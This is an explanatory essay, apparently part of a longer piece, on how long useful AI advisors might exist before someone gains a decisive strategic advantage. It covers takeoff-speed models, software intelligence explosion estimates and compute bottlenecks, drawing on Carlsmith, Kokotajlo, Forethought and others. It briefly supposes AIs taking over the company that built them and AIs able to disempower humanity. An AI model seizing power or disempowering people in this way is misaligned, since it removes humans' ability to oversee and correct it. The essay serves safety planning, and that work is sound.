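# How long society may have useful AI advisors before AI confers a decisive advantage

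## What the interval is and how its length is calculated

Companies and governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write software, draft documents and summarise evidence. If these systems keep improving, their advice may become good enough to improve the decisions of ministers and company boards. If they improve further, one of them, or a group of people who control one, may become able to impose its will on everyone else. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much time lies between those two points. Some expect no usable time, some expect months, and others many years.

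The window is the interval between the first useful AI advisors and the first decisive AI capability. Its length matters because of the decisions people must make during it, such as whether to slow AI development and on what terms rival states could agree to do so. People can use good AI advice on those decisions if the window lasts years, but if it lasts only a few weeks, they will have to decide with roughly the judgment they have now.

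### The opening: a useful AI advisor

A useful AI advisor is an AI system whose advice measurably improves the judgment of capable people on important decisions. Requiring that it help capable people sets a high standard, because a system that lifts a layman to the level of a competent civil servant may add nothing for a minister who already has competent civil servants. Saving time is not enough either. A good summary of a 400-page report saves the minister a day, but her decision may be no better.

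What counts as useful also depends on the decision. For example, a minister might have to decide whether her country should sign a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. She would need to know whether a rival will reach a dangerous capability within five years if nobody signs, and whether inspectors could catch a signatory that cheated in a hidden data centre. She would also need a sense of what the other side would accept in return for stricter inspections, and she would have to decide how much economic growth to give up for a given cut in risk.

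AI could plausibly help with most of this. In his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists forecasting, negotiation and the design of commitments that other parties can verify, including monitoring mechanisms on chips. These kinds of help would probably not all arrive at once. Carlsmith points out that forecasting offers concrete, quantitative feedback for training and grading a system. The minister's staff could give the system a few hundred settled questions whose answers it could not have seen, compare its results with those of their own analysts, and know fairly soon how far to trust it. Engineers can test an inspection scheme by trying to cheat it. Bargaining advice is much harder to grade, because the negotiation happens once and nobody sees how it would have gone otherwise. Advice on trading growth against risk can't be checked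 against a correct answer, and the most an advisor could do there is help the minister choose more wisely by her own standards.

A system might give useful advice on how far behind a rival's programme is but not on whether to sign an agreement. The window therefore has a separate opening date for each kind of decision. Carlsmith similarly suggests that AI may become able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than it needs for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

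Carlsmith treats what people manage to get out of a system as a separate condition from what the system can do. If a minister has a highly capable system that isn't allowed to read the intelligence files, or that no one in the ministry believes, the interval has not yet started for that minister.

### The closing: a decisive strategic advantage

The usual name for the end of the interval, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The holder may be a human group, such as a state or a company, or the AI itself, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, imagines such a case in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a critique of his own earlier post. In it, AIs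 take over the corporation that built or bought them, and the corporation then takes over the United States government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

Kokotajlo also distinguishes having the advantage from using it. The holder might be too cautious or ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. The interval still ends when someone gains the advantage, because from then on everyone else's decisions stand only as long as the holder allows.

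How much capability a decisive advantage requires depends on what the rest of the world can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, gives the example of a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. By the same logic, if defenders use AI to harden computer networks and watch for pathogens, the interval ends later. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction, because domination may require safety from every existing or future attack. This is a problem for anyone who plans by the strict definition, because an AI or a group could become able to cause a catastrophe before the interval ends.

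The end of the interval is also hard to date, even in hindsight. In an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one member offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples because each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by disease and large numbers of local allies. The same member thought the United States might have held a decisive advantage in its first year with the atom bomb, and another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. If people still disagree about cases like these, a forecast that the interval will end in a particular month deserves little trust.

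Some decisions become irreversible before anyone gains a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo writes that his attention has shifted from decisive advantages to potential "points of no return", after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call several such matters "forks in the road", including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. They expect the world to have to settle them far faster than human institutions work. Similarly, if the minister's treaty relies on inspectors who count chips, it may become unworkable once enough unregistered chips are in circulation, even if a decisive advantage is still years away. The usable part of the window for a given decision therefore ends at that decision's own deadline or at the decisive advantage, whichever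 comes first.

### Takeoff speed

Most of the published argument is about a related quantity, the speed of takeoff, which is the time AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Bostrom distinguished three classes of takeoff, which Katja Grace set out for the same reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

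Bostrom's labels are now slightly dated. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to a widely read 2025 scenario, gave median dates of July 2027 for an AI that could take over the work of the best human AI researchers and April 2028 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people would call that nine-month gap a very fast takeoff, but Bostrom's classes make it a moderate one.

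The classes are based on a simple equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it (the effort and skill that go into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). Bostrom focused on what he called crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. After crossover, each improvement to the system adds optimization power, which tends to speed up further improvement. Whether growth then explodes or peters out depends on how fast recalcitrance rises.

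In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different measure, based on the world economy rather than on progress inside the AI project. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, he counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, therefore, AI will have transformed the world well before the most extreme growth begins.

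The two measures can give different results. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may develop gradually and still fail the economic test, because it can make up a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it makes up most of it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the AI sector starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays constant. After about four and a half years, world output begins a one-year doubling, having grown by only half in the previous four years. Under Christiano's test, this would not count as a slow takeoff, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

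This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the economic test when calculating the length of the window. The minister's advisor could have been excellent for three of those four years with hardly any visible effect on the statistics.

### The milestones in order

Forecasters usually divide progress toward superintelligence into stages. An early stage is the automated coder, the AI Futures Project's term for AI that fully automates an AI company's coding work. Under the definition in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached this stage if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

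Even with an automated coder, people may still have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Full automation of AI research comes when AI systems can do that too, so that improving AI needs no human researchers, and superintelligence comes after that.

Neither end of the window has a fixed place in this order. A useful advisor may well appear before the automated coder, since forecasting better than a ministry's analysts does not obviously require the ability to replace an engineering department. It could also appear later. One of Carlsmith's practical worries is that AI may become capable of safety work long after it can automate AI research, and the same could be true of political judgment, which is harder to train because it is harder to grade. The window could close before superintelligence exists, because a state with a large army might need only a modest lead in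 AI to gain a decisive advantage. An AI company with no army might not gain one until some time after it has built a superintelligence.

### The formula

Full automation of AI research makes a natural place to cut the window in two, because the pace of progress may change sharply there. The length of the window, W, in years, is then

W = D1/s1 + D2/s2 + L

D1 is the distance in capability from the first useful advisors to full automation of AI research. D2 is the distance from full automation to AI strong enough to yield a decisive advantage, which many forecasts place at superintelligence. The unit for both is a year of progress at the recent pace. If D1 is 3, AI that kept improving at that pace would take three years to cover the distance.

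The speed-up factors s1 and s2 are the pace of AI progress over each stretch divided by the recent pace. At a factor of 1, the pace is unchanged, and at 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. The factor can fall below 1 if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace gives an example of how small such a factor can be when a tool helps with only part of the work. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time. Its next improvements then come 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products instead supported nearly everything its staff did, the same 10 per cent gain would make the staff almost 10 per cent more productive. Much of the disagreement about s1 is over how much of AI research AI tools affect, and what happens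 to the rest.

L is the physical lag, the time needed to turn superior AI into superior power in the world. Factories, weapons and power stations take time to build even for someone who knows exactly how to build them. L might be close to zero if the advantage comes from hacking or persuasion, and could be years if it comes from an army of robots.

An earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, also divided a distance by a speed. The distance was the time human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and the speed was how many times faster AI would make the work go. The forecasters estimated that humans alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one that vastly exceeds them, and that AI would make the work go 25 times faster at the start of that stretch and 250 times faster at the end. Those 19 years of work would take about nine months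 at 25 times the pace and four weeks at 250 times. The forecast's median dates are four months apart, which is about what a speed that rises along the way would give. The forecasters added a disclaimer to the page in December 2025, and the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The 80 per cent interval around the 19 years is still instructive, because it ran from 2.3 to 380 years, which made the distance at least as uncertain as the speed.

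A climbing speed also affects how to read s1 and s2. Each is an average over its stretch, and the slow parts count most because they take the most time, so one very fast month near the end hardly shortens the stretch. A project that covers half the distance at twice the recent pace and the other half at ten times takes as long as one that runs at 3.3 times throughout, well below the simple average of 6.

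Takeoff speed enters the formula mainly through s2. Raising s2 shrinks D2/s2 towards zero but leaves D1/s1 + L unchanged, so someone who expects a very fast takeoff can consistently expect a long window, provided advisors become useful early. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that advisors become useful three years' worth of progress before full automation (D1 = 3), that research over that stretch runs at 1.5 times the recent pace (s1 = 1.5), that the physical lag L is six months, and that D2 is 10. If s2 is 5, the stretch after full automation takes two years and the window lasts four and a half. If s2 is 100, that stretch takes about five weeks and the window still lasts 2.6 years. If advisors instead become useful only at full automation, D1 is zero, and the window lasts two and a half years when s2 is 5 and about seven months when s2 is 100.

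The word "mainly" needs some care. The feedback that would make s2 enormous starts before full automation, and whatever makes that feedback strong afterwards probably raises s1 beforehand too. Very capable AI might also shorten L. The physical lag adds its full length only if nobody starts building until the AI is ready. If a government had already been stockpiling robots for years, less of the lag would remain.

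The formula also simplifies by putting capability on a single scale, though a system can be superb at code and mediocre at diplomacy. One reader of Carlsmith's essay made this objection to his diagrams but granted that the simplification was reasonable for a toy model. Calculating D1 separately for each kind of decision is a practical remedy, as with the minister's forecasts and her bargaining. If the decisive capability arrives before full automation, D2 drops out and D1 ends when that capability arrives. If it arrives before the useful advisor does, there is no window.

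### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The best-known idea close to the window is Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot". This is a zone of capability in which frontier AI systems can radically improve society's ability to handle AI safely, if people succeed in drawing those capabilities out. The systems must also have no way to disempower humanity that has more than a trivial chance of succeeding, given the countermeasures in place.

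On his account, AI has to improve three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track how dangerous a given development is, and capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it. The minister's treaty is an example of capability restraint.

Carlsmith's sweet spot starts at a higher level of AI capability than the window does. An AI that makes a minister's forecasts noticeably better is already a useful advisor, though it may be far from radically improving anything. The sweet spot also ends at a different point, when AI systems become able to disempower humanity. If a general used an obedient AI to seize the world, the window would end, but Carlsmith's second condition would still be met. Conversely, AIs might become able to disempower humanity together before any one of them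 could dominate the world alone, and then the sweet spot would end while the window was formally still open.

The larger difference is that a zone of capability has no fixed duration, because the time it takes to cross depends on the pace of progress. Kokotajlo had argued in a post that a leading AI project could keep its lead through a takeoff. In a later review of that post, he recognized that he had conflated a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. Similarly, if the sweet spot would take five years to cross at the recent pace, the same zone would take six months at ten times that pace.

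Carlsmith lists the worry that AI development will "blow through the sweet spot so fast it doesn't matter". He says that versions of this worry can put different weight on the size of the zone, the default speed of progress, and people's ability to slow down. Size corresponds to D and speed to s, and deliberate slowing lowers s. If people can exercise only limited restraint, he sees a case for using it inside the zone, because the extra time there can go into AI-driven improvements that weaker systems could not have made. He does not argue for this strongly, since he writes that a strategy of racing to the brink and promising to slow down at the last second "justifiably" invites scepticism, and that early restraint may make later restraint easier.

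## The case that a software-driven takeoff leaves months to about two years

A chip factory takes years to build, but a company can use a better training algorithm immediately on machines it already owns. If AI can keep finding such improvements by itself, progress after full automation of AI research doesn't have to wait for new hardware, and s2, the speed-up factor for that period, could be large. People who expect a short window think this will take AI from the level of the best human researchers to far beyond it within months, or at most about two years. Ordinary improvements of the kind AI companies already make would be enough if they came quickly, so this view doesn't need to assume a sudden breakthrough.

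### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes the loop for a company that has just fully automated its AI research and gets no new chips afterward. It uses "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, such as model design, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools.

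The company starts with a huge research staff of AI copies, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and the same chips can run copies once training ends. Eth and Davidson estimate that they could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model from early 2025, and many millions within a few years. By comparison, they think perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, and most of them don't work on leading systems.

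The copies look for better software. When they find some, the company's existing chips can run more copies, or more capable ones, which then look for the next improvement. The first systems to match human experts may need a great deal of computation. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the computation required to fall soon afterwards, since the copies are working partly on reducing it. They estimate that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months when they wrote, and that after full automation it would double roughly every month or two.

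Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four AIs take four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead needs three papers and the third needs 4.5, they take one and a half months and just over one month, and later doublings keep getting faster. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite eight months from the start, though physical limits would end it before then. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice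 as many papers as the last, and slows when it needs more.

### Returns to research

The usual measure of this is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, which halves the time a given amount of work takes, so in the simplest model each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

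At an r of 1.2, that ratio is 0.89. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes about 27 days, and twelve doublings, which make software about 4,000 times as efficient, take just under seven months. Even an endless series of doublings would take only about nine months, so in practice the process stops when software reaches its limits. At an r of 0.8, the ratio is 1.19 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The company would get almost seven doublings in the first year and about three in the second.

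So an r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast first year. Eth and Davidson work through a case with an r of 0.7, in which AI can already do all of a researcher's job and software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. They compare this very roughly with the recent yearly improvement from chips and software combined. At the other extreme, with an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so if the first took one month, all the rest together would take less than two months.

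Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, because r relates effort to results whoever does the work. The best data come from the research group Epoch AI, which studied progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months, while the number of researchers, Epoch's proxy for effort, also grew. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

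Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out important gains. The studies count only efficiency, but a model that can do something new may be far more useful than one that does existing tasks at half the price. The studies also omit later additions such as fine-tuning, which multiply the gains from better training. Correcting for either omission might double r, and with both in mind, their best guess for recent AI software is between 1 and 4. That range isn't implausibly high for the industry, since Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 5 for graphics chips, though that estimate may be too high.

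They then cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose chips stay the same. In the period Epoch studied, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the added computing power. People who expect hardware to limit the pace of progress mainly dispute the size of this cut. Eth and Davidson argue that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments or move to kinds of research that need less computing. Their evidence for small experiments is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

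The range of 0.5 to 2 includes values below and above 1, so the historical data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Headcounts are also a crude measure of research effort, and improving image recognition may not much resemble improving a general-purpose AI. Eth and Davidson claim only that acceleration is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it.

Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train each new model, which can be several months. If every generation needed a long training run, doubling times could not shrink to weeks. But a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If a run takes two months and efficiency rises thirtyfold, the company could cut the run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay the acceleration rather than prevent it.

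### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, turns the argument into a simulation. It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each working at 30 times human speed, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Chips stay fixed as before, and people don't pause the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The simulation draws its four main inputs at random from these ranges:

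| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The five said such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, averaging about 5, which corresponds to 10 times for software alone. Estimating each source of speed-up separately gave a total of 28 times for software, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden deliberately set their median at 8, below all three software estimates, because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

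Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch's figure of 1.4. They double it to allow for new capabilities, then raise it to 4 for gains after the main training run. They lower it to 3 for slower growth in computing power for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers may have been making easy discoveries each time larger computers became available. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Most of these steps are judgements, and the result is so close to 1 that a modest change to any of them could turn acceleration into slowdown.

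The distance to the limits is even more uncertain. Forethought's calculation starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10^24 computer operations, and it assumes that training the first AI to fully automate research takes 10^28. This suggests AI training could become around ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning must also be far from optimal, since people have short lives and spend much of them on things unrelated to their work. Adding up guesses for such factors gives 6 to 16 years of further progress. But Forethought notes that this implies efficiency gains much larger than any yet recorded. Epoch found a hundredfold gain over three years for one older model, GPT-2, and no examples of much larger gains.

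The fourth input, p, is needed because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of progress, since they duplicate each other's work and have to share the chips for experiments. At the median p of 0.3, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 23 per cent. The length of each doubling now changes by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)), so progress accelerates much more gradually than in the simplest model. At an r of 1.2, the factor rises from 0.89 to 0.97, and a series that starts with a one-month doubling takes about 29 months instead of nine. The simulation starts faster, with a first doubling of about 11 days at the median, partly because it counts improvements in capability as well as efficiency. But r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. From a median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, or a little under two years' worth of progress,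 and the doublings then get longer.

In 57 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. Forethought rounds these figures to 60 and 20 per cent. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in 41 and 12 per cent of the simulations. These are years of total AI progress, which recently came about equally from software and more computing power. Since computing power stays fixed in the simulations, it takes six years' worth of software progress to equal three years of total progress.

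The initial jump in speed accounts for much of the first result. If software progress became eight times as fast and held that pace, it would deliver four years of total progress in a year. Three years of progress in one year requires a steady sixfold speed-up. The simulation draws the initial speed-up from between 2 and 32, with each doubling equally likely, so about 60 per cent of draws exceed six before any further acceleration or slowdown. The four-month results depend much more on the feedback loop. Ten years of progress in four months would require a steady speed-up of 60, far above the range, so the 12 per cent of runs that reach it must accelerate a great deal after the start. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 therefore has most reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, and can still expect a year of unusually fast progress.

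In the formula for the window, these results are estimates of s2, averaged over a year. They don't cover D1, the physical lag L, or D2, the amount of progress that separates full automation from a decisive advantage. If the median initial speed-up held steady, s2 would be 4. AI would then make three years of progress in nine months and eight years of progress in two years, so values of D2 in that range lead to a forecast of roughly "months to about two years". If D2 were 15 years of progress, the same pace would take nearly four years, and software might reach its limits on the way.

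Forethought points out that it took three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It cites one estimate that six more years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million far more capable ones, each working four times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They extrapolate trends without modelling how AI would make the improvements. They assume that each doubling of computing power, or its equivalent in better software, will keep improving AI as much as it has so far, which may be too optimistic if high-quality data become expensive to produce. They also hold the supply of chips fixed, which makes the estimate more conservative,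 since a real company would probably keep buying them. Allowing for the time to retrain each model hardly changes the results. In another version, which starts from AI well short of full automation and lets its contribution grow over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. They attribute this to the higher starting values they gave r and the distance to the limits.

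### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of December 2025, starts its takeoff forecasts earlier, at the automated coder. At that point people still choose and interpret experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. The next stage ends at full automation, when AI matches the best human researcher's taste. The last stage ends at superintelligence, which the model defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The forecasts therefore cover the last part of D1 and, if a decisive advantage requires superintelligence, all of D2.

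Research taste matters so much in the model because an automated coder will eventually run short of useful code to write. Experiments then have to wait for chips, so faster progress depends on choosing better experiments. If AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, research can accelerate through better taste alone. In the model's median case it does not, and each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improved. The doublings would get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they would shorten at least as sharply as the project assumed in *AI 2027*. The simulated takeoffs are faster than taste alone would make them because the supply of chips also grows.

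Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, ran it with his own inputs. The model gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in less than three years, with a median of about five years. Lifland himself expects a faster takeoff and raised these probabilities to 30 and 60 per cent, which is consistent with a median of about two years. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, and his median is about a year and a half.

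The gap between five years and two comes mostly from things the model leaves out. It does not include AI that designs and manufactures chips or automates the wider economy, which Lifland thinks might matter within as little as a year. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into research that needs fewer experiments. He grants that unknown mistakes in a model are usually a reason to expect slower progress, but for takeoff he finds the reasons to expect faster progress stronger.

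His adjustments raise the chance that takeoff takes less than a year by only four percentage points, and the chance that it takes less than three years by 17. They still leave a 40 per cent chance that it takes longer than three years. Anyone who trusts the model's output more than its makers' adjustments would expect takeoff to last considerably longer than two years. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder, and writes that takeoff is "very poorly understood". He did not expect much evidence on takeoff speed within the following year, and thought that disputes over how to model it mattered more than better data.

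The AI Futures Project and Forethought reach broadly compatible conclusions by different routes, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Forethought used interviews conducted for *AI 2027* when estimating the initial speed-up, and Lifland gave feedback on its paper. They still differ on how fast the explosion would be, since Forethought's simulation gives only about a 20 per cent chance of one faster than the median in *AI 2027*.

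In 2026 the project moved its forecasts for the automated coder earlier. In the December model, earlier starts tend to come with faster passages to superintelligence, though starting earlier does not by itself shorten the passage. Among simulations that reach an early version of the coding milestone in 2027, 35 per cent have doublings that shorten more sharply than those in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Eth and Davidson offer a reason to expect this. The sooner AI research is fully automated, the further software is likely to be from its limits, and the more likely r is still to be above 1. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real. He suggests that if the milestone comes late, companies will have so many chips by then that takeoff could be extremely fast.

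### Cotra's twelve months

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting since 2018, said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 that once AI has automated AI research, the default path might be "12 months to extremely powerful, uncontrollable superintelligence" that could easily take over the world. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarised the interval as "perhaps a year or less", but elsewhere in the conversation she spoke of a window of 12 months, two years or six years before everything goes "totally crazy".

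Her interval runs from full automation to something close to a decisive advantage, so it corresponds to D2/s2 with little or no physical lag to add. Her estimate is a judgement, and she does not derive it from a model in the interview. It is useful mainly as the considered opinion of someone who has followed the arguments closely, and even so, the top of her range is six times the bottom.

The whole window would be twelve months only if AI gave no useful advice before full automation. If a minister's AI advisor became useful when full automation was still two years away at the recent pace of research, and research then ran at one and a half times that pace, the minister would have another 16 months. Cotra agrees that people should use AI on these problems as soon as it can help, but she focuses on the period after full automation because much more AI labour will be available then and people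 will have so little time left to use it.

She also says that such a short interval would be useful only if people can notice that it has begun and it lasts at least six months or a year even without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from a threshold of general ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, she says, the plan of using AI to manage the danger would not work. The plan could also fail over a full year if the AIs that automate research are good at nothing else. Companies train their systems hardest on coding and AI research, and Cotra worries that their skills in negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy will lag behind.

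AIs that are good at AI research usually could help close that gap, and she suggests using them to build systems that are better at the neglected skills. But this also takes time. If a company needed three months to turn its automated researchers into an advisor reliable enough for treaty negotiations, the minister would have only nine months of a twelve-month interval left to use it.

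## The case that hardware limits leave several years or more

People who expect a longer window doubt that millions of AI researchers could keep improving software on the chips their company already owns, as the forecasts of months to about two years assume. An AI researcher may have an idea in seconds, but testing it usually requires chips to train a model and measure the result. If chips limit the number of tests, extra researchers would mostly add ideas that have to wait for testing. Progress would then stay close to the pace at which the world adds hardware, even after AI research is fully automated, and s2 would stay close to 1.

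### Why AI research needs chips

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to a model's design would make training 10 per cent cheaper. She trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares them. If the change helps, she tries it on larger models, because a result from a small model may not hold at the scale her company needs.

Experiments appear to use most of a leading company's research chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute (computing power) in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent. Automated researchers also run on chips, so they would compete with experiments for them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That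 share probably started tiny, but it can't keep growing for long without cutting into experiments.

Small experiments only partly make up for the shortage. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it trains with little. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it as an example of software progress that depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite another group's estimate that algorithmic progress in the main training phase is 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. Because software progress depends on growing hardware in this way, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r, the returns to research, for a company whose hardware stays the same.

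Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time an AI takes to help build its successor the "generation time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that however large each improvement is, capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. Growth could still be very fast if the generation time didn't shrink this way, because each generation could be a bigger step than the last. But if every generation needed a three-month run, only four would fit in a year, and each would have to deliver two and a half years of progress to make ten years of progress in that year.

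Training time alone is probably not enough to produce a long window. As Eth and Davidson argued, a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. It can also improve a model after the main run, and some techniques have improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. The shortage of compute for experiments is harder to get around.

### The ceiling on speed

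Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI research as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

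For example, when γ and σ are both 0.5, the formula matches a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the waiting remains, so even unlimited labour can't make the project more than twice as fast.

With K fixed, the speed-up from adding labour has a ceiling only if the elasticity σ is below 1. If K and L both start at 1, the ceiling is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). With equal weights and σ at about 0.83 (five sixths), that is 32. The table gives the speed-up for several amounts of labour, with equal weights throughout.

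| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | about 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a company gets nearly all the benefit from its first tenfold increase in labour. At 0.83, even a thousandfold increase leaves it at less than a third of the ceiling. The ceilings also depend on the weights. Giving compute a weight of 0.7 lowers them from 2 and 32 to about 1.4 and 6, while a weight of 0.3 raises them to about 3.3 and 400. Duplicated work reduces the gains further. Whitfill and Wu make the pace of progress proportional to F^λ, where F is research effort and λ is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate more of each other's work. At a λ of 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 8 times faster.

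Even that speed-up would fade, because good ideas get harder to find as software improves. If r is 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software about twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Software efficiency has recently risen about threefold a year by one common estimate, so a twofold gain equals roughly eight months of progress at that rate. A 32-fold increase in research effort would eventually add a little over three years of progress. In this scenario, automating research gives a company a one-off gain, and afterwards it has to wait for more chips.

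If the elasticity is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

### What the estimates show

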